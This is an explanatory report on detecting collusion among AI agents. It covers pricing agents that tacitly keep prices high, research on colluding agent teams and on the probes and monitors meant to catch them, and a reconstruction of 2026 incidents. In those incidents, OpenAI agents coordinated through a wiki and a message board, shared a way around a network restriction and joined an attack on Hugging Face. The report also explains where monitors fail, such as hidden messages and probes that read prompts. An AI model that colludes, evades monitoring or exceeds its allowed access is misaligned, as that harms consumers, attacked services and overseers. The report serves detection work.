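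Some of the matching prices were coincidence. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, before any of them had seen another's price. Isolated copies of the same model would have opened at the same price. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price settled at $3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit.

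Later prices depended on what rivals charged. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own prices. After that, Gemini sellers did so only 22% of the time and Claude sellers only 18%. An investigator who forced a price cut late in the run would often have seen no response, even though earlier responses had helped determine where the price settled.

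Studies disagree somewhat on whether sellers need to run on the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between the agents weakened tacit collusion. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed markets, with an average index of 0.31, and uniform ones, with 0.40. The effect depended on which models were mixed, and two Gemini sellers with two Claude sellers did better than four of either. An investigator therefore shouldn't rule out coordination just because the sellers use different models.

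### Auditing the sellers

Most of these tests require copies of the sellers' programs, which a regulator may not have. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that the methods available to a regulator depend on what the law lets it see.

| What the investigator has | Possible test | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Public prices | Screens for unusually stable prices or sudden changes | Changes in costs or demand |
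| One seller's prices, sales and costs | Regret | Wrong cost figures, or a seller's honest mistakes |
| Programs that answer queries | Map of how prices move from every starting point | A return to high prices that has nothing to do with punishment |
| Copies of the whole market | Forced price cut | High prices that last without punishment |

The strategy-graph audit covers the third case. The authority switches off each program's learning and checks what price it would charge in every situation. It then draws a graph with an arrow from each situation to the one that would follow. Calvano and colleagues drew such a graph for one of their sessions. All 225 situations led to the same pair of high prices, after six steps on average, and prices typically fell before they rose. The authority looks for signs of collusion in the structure of the graph, so it doesn't need to know the sellers' costs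 or customers' demand. But an agent that reads 100 past periods and its own notes has far too many situations to map this way.

Measuring regret requires less access. Regret is the profit a seller lost by not choosing the best alternative. When both shops charge $1.92, each earns 34 cents per potential customer but could have earned 41 cents by charging $1.66 if the other's price had stayed the same, so each shop's regret is 7 cents. At the competitive price, each shop's regret would be zero.

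By design, this calculation leaves out how the other shop would respond. A regret audit therefore can't show whether a shop that passes up 7 cents every day does so because it expects a response or because it is bad at setting prices. The audit also examines one seller at a time, so it doesn't identify the other members of a group.

The result also depends on which alternative prices the test considers. A weak version compares what the seller earned with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a case in which two sellers pass this test even though they charge above competitive prices a substantial share of the time. They therefore use calibrated regret, checking for each price the seller charged whether another price would have earned more on those occasions.

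An earlier version of their audit only worked for programs that sometimes tried every possible price, so it would have failed competitive sellers that had good reasons to avoid some prices. The 2025 version calculates a seller's regret under the worst assumption about untried prices that fits the data, and the seller passes if its regret is still low.

The auditor also needs a good estimate of the seller's costs. A shop that charges $1.92 when its rival does the same would look perfectly competitive if its filters cost about $1.53 instead of $1. Hartline and colleagues found this problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers, where the audit correctly reported high regret when the auditor's range of possible costs was narrow and accurate, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost.

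### Market data alone

An outsider who sees only prices can use screens, which are statistical checks for patterns that collusion tends to produce. A price-variance screen looks for prices that move less than they should. If filter prices follow rising and falling costs in most towns but stay at $1.92 in one, the screen flags that town. A structural-break screen looks for a sudden change in the level of prices or in how they respond to costs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes electricity regulators that routinely use structural-break screens and look for bids that bunch together. An auditor then examines any flagged market more closely.

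A screen's error rate depends on the market and on where the investigator sets the threshold. Lee's results show how a screen for stable prices could flag nearly competitive markets and miss markets with high prices. DeepSeek sellers settled on a steady price in 14 of their 20 markets, but profit in at least four of these was close to the competitive level. GPT sellers never settled, so the screen would have missed all 20 of their markets, including 14 with prices far above the monopoly level. Cost and demand did not change in these markets, so the error rates would be different for real shops.

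In real markets, sellers also react to the same news and costs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that collusive and competitive price patterns can look very similar when conditions keep changing. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that honest bidders in one set of auction data moved together so much that a screen needed a very high threshold to keep false alarms at 5%.

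A comparison group helps more than a stricter threshold. Lee cites a study of places in Germany with two competing petrol stations. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A change in oil prices or taxes is an unlikely explanation because it should have affected both kinds of places. However, the study doesn't show whether the programs learned to respond to each other or both misjudged demand.

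*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes using simulation to supply the comparison. An investigator would generate prices from competing programs, colluding programs and programs that gradually stop experimenting, then check which of these the real prices resemble. The reliability of the result would depend on how closely the simulated programs match the ones sellers use.

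### The law's search for an agreement

Even convincing evidence of tacit collusion may not show that anyone broke the law. In the United States, collusion requires an agreement between the parties. Hartline and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that, under current legal theory, collusion there and in many other jurisdictions is illegal only if it involves overt communication. The sellers in these simulations share no data and communicate only through their prices. A forced price cut might reveal a consistent pattern of punishment but no agreement.

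*Learning to Charge More* observes that the algorithmic pricing cases brought in US courts so far involve an alleged agreement. The Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, alleges that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. In such cases, investigators can look for the shared data and for contracts with the software company.

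The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed identifying collusion by strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. His proposal would make the forced-deviation test directly relevant in court, although it would still miss sellers whose high prices last without punishment.

A seller's intent is also hard to establish. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, they received an assurance that it wouldn't. A seller could rely on such an answer in good faith and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high. In a 2026 speech, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said a company can't claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. His warning gives firms reason to check their agents, but it doesn't remove the need to prove an agreement.

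## Reading the messages and internal states of agents

A deployer that keeps records can see its agents' actions and read the messages they send each other, including those in private channels. If it also runs the model itself, it can record activations, the numbers that the model computes as it works. Researchers call this white-box access.

Evidence of cooperation remains inconclusive even with access to agents' messages and activations. Outcomes can show that some agents gained at the others' expense, but this may be luck. Messages may contain a plan that the agents never carry out. Activations can reveal covert cooperation when the messages look innocent, but it is often unclear what a pattern in them means.

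### A team with a private channel

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether some agents in a cooperative team will turn against the rest. In the main test, six agents share out tickets for a software project. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours. The team discusses who should do what, and then each agent claims one ticket or none. The team scores higher when it completes more tickets and more important ones. It loses points for the work each ticket takes, and loses more when the ticket doesn't suit the agent's skills. It also loses points when two agents claim the same ticket.

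The researchers pick two agents at random and open a private channel between them so that they have the chance to collude. In the unprompted condition, nothing else changes and the agents get no hint to collude. In the prompted conditions, the researchers tell the two agents that they belong to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. In some prompts, they also tell them to deceive the other agents.

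The researchers know every agent's skills and hours, so they can compare the team's score with the best possible one. As in the audits of sellers, they also calculate each agent's regret. Coalition advantage shows who bore the losses:

```
coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition
                      − average regret inside it
```

Suppose the two agents with the channel could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently, and the other four could have gained 3, 4, 4 and 5 points. The coalition advantage is 4 − 1, or 3. Two agents may also do well by luck, so the researchers ran the same set-ups without the private channel for comparison.

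An investigator can use this measure to test a suspected group, but not to find one. A team of six has 56 possible coalitions of two to five agents, and some will have an advantage by chance. The investigator would need other evidence, such as a log of private channels, to decide which coalitions to test.

### Planning to collude and doing it

The researchers also used a model judge, a language model that reads the agents' messages and scores them. It scored three things from 0 to 5: whether collusion occurred, whether agents tried to tamper with decisions in other channels, and whether they planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others.

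The first version of the study, from February 2026, compared six models with and without the private channel, using ten runs per condition. The table covers the unprompted condition.

| Models | More collusive messages | Higher coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | No | Yes |

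Nakamura and colleagues call the second row "collusion on paper". In one run, a Kimi K2 Instruct agent told its partner that it would claim a ticket a teammate had just chosen, so that the teammate would switch. It then reported that the strategy was working perfectly. But Kimi pairs gained little from such plans and missed better choices that were available. They did little better when they moved first, so the small gains weren't due to teammates taking the good tickets before them.

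A later version tested 19 models, again with ten runs per condition. Adding the private channel raised the average judge score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the average effect on actions may have been zero. Models whose messages became more collusive didn't reliably gain more from the channel.

Ten runs are too few to classify a single model, so the table above is tentative. The researchers ran more tests only on GPT-4.1 mini, which they picked because its effect already looked large. Over 50 runs, the channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers describe this result as exploratory.

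Some of the rise in judge scores may also reflect ordinary teamwork. Two agents that privately agree on who takes which ticket are coordinating but may be helping the team. On the simplest of the three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

Three people rated 36 transcripts to check the judge. The judge's ranking on whether collusion occurred agreed with the consensus of two raters almost as well as the third rater's did (0.63 compared with 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). Its ranking on tampering agreed less well (0.42, compared with 0.66 for the third rater). The sample was too small to establish that the judge was less reliable than a person.

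Reading private messages can still be useful to a deployer. In another test, a model read the private channel of pairs that had been told to collude, and posted what it found on the team's public board. Over 40 paired runs, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

A judge that sees only the public discussion has much less information. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, set up committees of three to eight agents that talked for four rounds and then voted between two options. In some committees, one or more agents had a secret instruction to steer the vote towards the option the evidence supported less. Colluders with partners also had a private channel, which the judges couldn't see.

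Two model judges each detected collusion in committees with an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote, compared with 0.67 before it, so most of their apparent success came from seeing the result. When the researchers counted only successful collusion, a rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990. In 57% of all attempts, no colluder had argued for that option in public before the vote. Models can also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, so even a complete transcript may not reveal the coordination.

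### Scoring each agent's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers record the activations of agents known to be colluding or honest, and the probe learns which combinations of activations distinguish the colluding agents from the honest ones. It can then score agents whose status is unknown.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on a card game in which colluding agents signalled secretly. They scored each agent separately, then combined the scores into one for the group. The best method of combining scores had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for each of four models. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts and caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even when given examples from the probes' training data. However, no single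 method of combining scores was best on every task, and an investigator wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

The scores can also suggest who belongs to the group. Mohsin and Rahman compare every possible set of suspects *C* with the remaining agents *R*:

```
score(C) = (average in C − average in R) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|)
```

Here |*C*| and |*R*| are the numbers of agents in the two sets. If five agents score 4.0, 3.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the group score is 4.0 for the first two together, 2.7 for the first alone and 2.8 for the first three, so the rule selects the first two. On the committees, this rule identified the colluders almost perfectly before the vote.

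The probe had mostly learned to recognise which agents had received the secret instruction to collude. In earlier tests, every colluder had received that instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well without detecting whether an agent had decided to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had declined. These agents then refused in the private channel.

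| Probe | What it had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by the published method | Colluders from decliners | 0.46 |
| Trained with decliners among the honest agents | Colluders from decliners | 1.00 |
| The same probe | Colluders from decliners, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents that chose freely whether to join | Colluders from decliners, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.73 |

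The perfect score in the second row came largely from the prompts, because only the decliners' prompts contained the extra instruction. When the researchers repeated the removal test with two other models and with a code-review task, AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the activations still contained some information about the decision. Removing the instruction also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop.

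A deployer that can read its agents' prompts can tell without a probe which agents were told to collude, but it still needs to know which ones decided to collude.

Probes also score agents one at a time, a limitation that matters more for identifying groups. Two agents that deceive the others for unrelated reasons could end up in the same set of suspects. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, the probe always flagged "colluders" that had no partners.

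### Measuring how two agents' states are related

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for links between agents instead of scoring each one separately. They ask whether knowing one agent's internal state makes another's easier to predict. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

```
I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]
```

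Suppose two agents each have a number in their state that is high half the time and low the other half. If the two numbers always match, their mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, and if they match half the time, as independent numbers would, it is 0. The researchers sorted each number's values into eight ranges instead of two, calculated mutual information for a sample of numbers from each pair of agents, and averaged the results.

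These averages become the edge weights of a graph. A spectral split then divides the graph where the connections are weakest. It approximately minimises the normalised cut:

```
Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)
```

The cut is the total weight of the edges between the two sides, and the volume of a side is the sum of its members' edge weights. Dividing the cut by volume discourages splits that separate only one weakly connected agent.

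In a group of four agents, P, Q, R and S, the pairs P–Q and R–S each have an edge of weight 0.5, and the other four edges have weight 0.1. Separating P and Q from R and S gives 0.4/1.4 + 0.4/1.4, or 0.57. Separating P from the other three gives 1.33, and separating P and R from Q and S gives 1.71. The first split is best because it has the lowest value.

Checking every split is impractical for large groups, so the researchers use the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix calculated from the edge weights. In the example, the eigenvector's entries are proportional to 1, 1, −1 and −1. The sign of each agent's entry determines its side of the split. Repeating the procedure on each side can reveal smaller groups.

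The method splits any graph, even one with no real groups, so the researchers also divide the average weight within the two sides by the average weight between them. In the example, this ratio is 5. A ratio near 1 means the split is probably meaningless.

The first test used twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The networks learned by trial and error and earned rewards for choosing the same action as their group and partner. The method's first split of the networks kept all three groups intact in four of five runs, and further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, rewards dipped briefly and then recovered, so they no longer showed that anything had changed. The method still found the new groups in all five runs.

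Shared targets explain these results more simply than influence between agents does. Each network's input included a target shared with its group and another shared with its partner, but not the other agents' actions. While the networks' weights stay fixed, two of these agents can have related states only because they received the same targets. The test therefore shows that the method can identify agents with a common source of information, but not that it can detect contact or a joint plan.

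The negative control supports this reading. The researchers trained twelve agents separately, each to copy one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, so clustering by behaviour recovered the three groups perfectly. Their internal states contained no clear groups when each agent received its own random inputs (the ratio was 1.01), but groups appeared when all the agents received the same inputs. Independent inputs should have erased the groups in the first test as well. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can't distinguish direct interaction from common input.

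The language-model test used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of separate agents. The researchers gave it descriptions of four people, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its internal states at the four names as if they were agents. When the text described two teams, the split matched them in all five runs of 200 prompts each. When the text described one team of four, the split matched the same two pairs only once.

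The method also recovered the teams when the text described who worked with whom but didn't name any teams. When team labels contradicted the described interactions, the split followed the labels. The connections were weak, with a ratio of about 1.09 for the two-team descriptions. The test shows how one model represents a description of teamwork, so the result might not carry over to real agents. If it did, agents whose prompts named their teammates might look like a group even if they never worked together. Berg and colleagues recommend the method for screening and don't present it as a detector of collusion.

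### Three signals in an auction

Agents can also pass internal states to each other directly instead of writing messages, which saves time and computing power. A transcript would then show what the agents did but not what they told each other. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested a monitor for such exchanges in a simulated auction where cartel members tried to keep bids low. The researchers prepared a fixed code that made the lowest bids more likely and told the receiving agents to expect a private message. This reduced revenue by about 11 to 12 credits compared with independent bidding for three of the four models tested, but made almost no difference for the fourth, Vicuna-7B.

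The monitor uses three signals:

- **How unusual the message is.** It compares each number in the message with that number's usual range in neutral messages.
- **Whether the message changes the bid.** It compares the probabilities of the receiver's possible bids with those in a matched case where the message was blocked or replaced by a neutral one.
- **Which features the message contains.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each message with a few learned features, looks for features that are rare or absent in neutral messages.

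The second signal adds the fall in the expected bid to a measure of how much the bid probabilities changed, known as the KL divergence:

```
score = max(0, fall in expected bid) + 5 × KL divergence
```

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of bidding 100 credits and an 80% chance of bidding 110. After the message, the chances are reversed. The expected bid falls from 108 to 102, and the KL divergence is 0.83, so the score is 6 + 5 × 0.83, or about 10.2. The second term also raises the score of messages that change the probabilities without lowering the expected bid.

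The main version of the monitor applies the signals in order, and a message moves on to the next signal only if it exceeds a threshold on the previous one. The table gives the AUROC of each signal and of this sequence.

| Test | Positive cases | Unusual message | Changed bid | Unusual features | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents on the same model | Collusion through text or internal states | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.993 |
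| Two agents on different models | Collusion through text or internal states | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.629 | 0.854 |
| 25 to 100 bidders on the same model | Collusion through internal states only | 0.500–0.667 | 1.000 | 0.500–0.667 | 0.917–1.000 |

The first two rows combine two kinds of collusion. In the text cases, the agents' plan was public and the private channel carried only neutral content. So the figures of 0.993 and 0.854 don't measure how well the monitor detects hidden exchanges alone.

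The last row does, but there the change in bids was a perfect signal by itself, and requiring the other two made the result slightly worse in the smaller markets. This signal requires a matched case for comparison, which a deployer could create by rerunning the decision without the message, much like running isolated copies, but an outsider couldn't.

The larger markets also didn't make the cartel harder to find, because the monitor checked only the pairs of cartel members that the researchers had scheduled to communicate. With 100 bidders and a cartel of 20, it examined 20 exchanges, although the bidders could have formed 9,900 sender–receiver pairs. The test shows that the monitor can recognise the planted code when given the right pairs to check, but not that it can find 20 colluders among 100 bidders.

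### Groups that form without instructions

*Colosseum*, *Hidden Coalitions* and the auction study each planted something for their methods to find, so none of them tested whether its method could find agents that had met and started to cooperate on their own. The unprompted pairs in *Colosseum* came closest, but the researchers still chose the members and gave them a channel to communicate. The main tests were also small, with six agents, twelve simple networks or four names in a prompt. Some auctions had up to 100 bidders, but those all ran on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

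Rose and colleagues took probes trained on agents that were told to collude and applied them to other researchers' test environments, where agents colluded without being told to. The probes transferred only partially. In one environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a judge reading the text would have found almost no mention of it.

Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction in another way, by training the goal of colluding into some agents' weights. Their probes separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, even in messages written before any colluding agent had argued for the goal in public. This suggests that probes can detect more than a suspicious prompt. But the researchers still chose the goal, and the probes may have detected some other effect of the training.

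The probe trained on free choices is probably the better guide to what an investigator could expect. It caught 45% of collusion attempts in committees at a false positive rate of 1%, so if only one committee in 100 were colluding, most of the probe's flags would be wrong.

Many deployers couldn't use these probes because they lack access to the agents' activations. A company that rents a model from another firm usually receives only the model's text, and that firm has activations only for its own systems. Colosseum's measures need only messages and actions, so a deployer could apply them to a rented model. But the deployer would have to know how well each agent could have done by acting differently, which is much harder to estimate for open-ended work than for a list of tickets.

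## Two groups of OpenAI agents reconstructed in 2026

In 2026, investigators reconstructed two groups of agents that no researcher had planted. The first group wrote about 18,000 posts on public wikis, mostly in May and June. Outsiders reconstructed it from what the wikis had kept, and had to infer who controlled the agents. The second group attacked Hugging Face in July, and three investigators went to OpenAI to study the agents' logs. They knew from the start who controlled the agents, but still had trouble establishing which ones had taken part.

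### Posts on a dormant wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, four researchers searched the internet for traces of other AI agents. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) names them as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, Von Arx is chief executive of Nightingale, and news reports call the team the Nightingale collective. The four published their findings and data at collusion.wiki on 4 September.

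Most of the posts were on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents first managed to edit it on 24 May, and they made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The wiki's edit history keeps changes longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could restore all but a few of the pages that moderators had deleted. They couldn't see the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

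The agents had to look up facts on the web in several timed rounds, usually five. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited about 43 minutes, and then had 65 seconds for the next answer. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a shared page of answers was valuable.

The agents shared tasks, so they were probably part of the same job, but this doesn't show that they were in contact. Isolated copies of one model might also have saved similar links under similar headings. The agents' responses to each other are better evidence of contact. They asked for answers and pooled results. When a moderator began deleting pages, one agent told the others where to find a backup. Another posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later a different agent claimed to have used it successfully.

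It is less clear how so many agents arrived at the same obscure site. Willison suggests that later instances may have learned where to look during training. If so, two instances could both have learned of the wiki without any lineage or contact link between them. The agents may also have found it independently. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, what kinds of site agents with limited access might be able to write to, DSEWiki's type of software came second in its list of wikis. That makes the agents' choice of this type of wiki less surprising, but doesn't explain why they chose this particular one.

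### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

Many of the agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Roughly half of the names referred to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The names alone are weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because anyone can type a name into a wiki. But faking them across thousands of posts would be odd on a site that almost nobody read, since there was hardly anyone to deceive.

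Of some 17,000 edits on DSEWiki that appeared to come from agents, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other organisations use. If OpenAI would run such a job on Azure half of the time, and any other controller a quarter of the time, this finding would only double the odds that OpenAI was responsible. Having 17,000 edits instead of 100 barely strengthens the evidence, because a controller will often run all its agents on one cloud service.

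The page reads are more informative. DSEWiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, so the researchers had a record that normally only a site's host can see. Within several minutes of an edit from Azure, an address that OpenAI lists for its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages for its models, usually requested the same page. In June alone, the researchers counted 380,901 requests from such addresses. Another company's agents would have had no obvious reason to produce this pattern of edits and reads.

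The reads don't show which agent read whose post, because the log identifies the tool but not the agent using it. Some agents may only have been checking their own edits. The log therefore links the wiki to OpenAI's models but doesn't show that any two instances were in contact.

These three pieces of evidence would look much the same if an OpenAI customer had run the agents on Azure. The researchers give several reasons for thinking that OpenAI ran them itself:

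- The activity involved thousands of names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for a customer.
- The tasks resembled training or test material, but the researchers couldn't find them in any public collection.
- Agents tried things that OpenAI's safeguards for outside customers would probably have blocked.
- From 21 June, visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI browsed the pages as a person would. The agents stopped the next day.

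The stop is striking because the agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. If it was unrelated to the visits and equally likely to come on any day of the six weeks, the chance of it coming the day after the first visit was about 1 in 42. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees based on similar browsing behaviour, which is weaker evidence than registration.

However, the same sequence would have occurred if OpenAI had noticed a customer's agents and cut them off. Agents also made a few more edits on 1 and 2 July, so the stop wasn't complete. The sequence is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI intervened, but weaker evidence that the agents were OpenAI's own.

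### Why 3,700 names are not 3,700 agents

The researchers counted more than 3,700 distinct names. An agent could choose a new name for each post, so there may have been fewer agents than names.

The number of agents may also be higher, because agents could choose the same name. The words in a name reflected the agent's task, and the date was apparently a random one that the agent had been told was the current date. If 50 agents with the same task all combined the same words with a random day of the year, there would be a 97% chance that at least two shared a name, and on average they would produce only about 47 different names. Many more agents could have shared a generic name such as "OpenAIResearcher".

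Agents that only read the wiki left no name. An outsider can't count the agents from repeated tasks either, since a deployer can give the same question to any number of instances. An outsider would need the agents' own logs or an identifier that the deployer assigned to each instance, as in the ID proposals discussed earlier.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, refers to "our agents" writing to several internet sites. This is the best evidence of who controlled the agents, since a company has little reason to claim responsibility for such an incident falsely. But it doesn't establish that each name belonged to a separate agent.

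Nolan notes that the statement also left out what OpenAI had known and when. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier, and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when.

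### Matching the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI

At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had enough information to identify the attackers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had attacked its internal systems and began to revoke the affected credentials. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials found in the investigation. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

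OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents on 7 July to take ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI intends its agents to be isolated in most training and testing, although it lets some delegate work to others. But agents in this test noticed one another's activity in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and turned part of it into a message board.

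Contact with one another set the members of this group apart from the other agents. Lineage links would have been little help in finding them, because OpenAI had launched all the agents for the same experiments and most of those agents never used the board.

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

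### How the investigators counted the messages

OpenAI supplied a copy of the part of the store that had served as the main board. It contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix that agents used for messages. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher checked the other entries and found no sign of deliberate communication.

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, because each entry could hold only a small amount of text. The investigators used text patterns to sort the entries and reassembled the fragments where they could. They obtained these figures for 7 to 13 July:

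| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| File fragments | 972,978 |
| Files made up of those fragments | 5,161 |
| Other messages that fit a category, such as questions or results | 70,288 |
| Entries that fit no category, probably mostly file fragments | 75,169 |

The files and categorised messages add up to 75,449, which METR reports as more than 70,000. Counting every entry as a message would overstate the traffic about fifteenfold. A separate count based on the agents' logs came to about 110,000, partly because it included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

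Agents had also used another board about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. This was consistent with what the investigators saw, although they didn't check the figure carefully.

### From 285 transcripts to about 1,200 agents

The investigators needed transcripts to count the agents. Each transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators then took 15 messages about the attack from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote those messages. At first they found only three of these agents. OpenAI found six, and after a larger check it estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

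For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address followed by "zz". The search found 1,196 transcripts, consistent with the reported figure of roughly 1,200 agents. An internal research model produced 1,074 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, produced the other 122. Searching for contact with the board found nearly all of the group, most of which a search for suspicious actions had missed. However, it would also match an agent that only read the board.

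The new transcripts brought the set to about 1,300. To check its coverage, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and could attribute six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but with one message in 100 unattributed, the true share could be as low as about 95%. The transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity because many have gaps or end early.

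The total also depends on the dates. More agents discovered the board after 13 July and began using methods they found there, but the figure of 1,200 excludes them because they fell outside the agreed period.

### How many agents joined the attack

The investigators got the figure of about 700 by having GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and mark any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly intended to help the attack, such as searching for exposed credentials. "Participant" therefore covers agents that only looked for a way in as well as those that broke into servers.

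Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. At least 167 of the 700 participants were not among those 533, and many of them discovered the board later and joined the attack soon afterwards.

The total is probably more reliable than the list of participants. If 700 of 1,200 agents had participated, and the classifier mislabeled 5% of participants and 5% of non-participants, it would miss 35 participants and wrongly add 25 other agents. Its total of 690 would be almost correct, but it would have misclassified 60 agents. METR gives no error rate for this classification.

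### Names and copied habits

Agents on the board chose their own names, as agents on the wiki had. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until the third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name, taken from its task. Their transcripts were nearly complete, so they could trace almost any message to its author. They found that a name usually belonged to one agent, which the wiki researchers had no way to check.

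Similar names could still mislead an investigator. Three agents called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F, apparently because they all had task 23619. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed that the message came from whoever had first claimed the name with that key, but that first claim was itself unverified. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

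The transcripts also helped to distinguish copying from coincidence. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea. The investigators think it did so independently, because it described mailboxes in its reasoning as a possible new convention. In the earliest clear case of copying they found, an agent looked into another agent's mailbox, decided to follow this new convention, and created its own. An outsider who could see only the mailboxes would probably have assumed that the idea spread from the first mailbox.

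### Tracing assignments through the group

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the main board, an agent with the same task and a larger budget arrived. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], with part of its name withheld. It received a file of notes from the first agent, then began assigning work to the other agents. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% two days later.

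These percentages understate PHASEONE[big]'s influence, because agents that accepted its assignments passed parts of them on. For one line of research, it assigned the work to three agents in turn and told them to recruit others. One recruit then received technical help from about half a dozen agents. A search for direct messages from PHASEONE[big] would miss some agents in such a chain.

The investigators drew 30 transcripts at random and found that nine of the agents had at some point received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 15% to 49%, or roughly 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents. This supports the claim that hundreds of agents received such work, but the sample is too small to give a precise number. Receiving an assignment doesn't prove that an agent carried it out.

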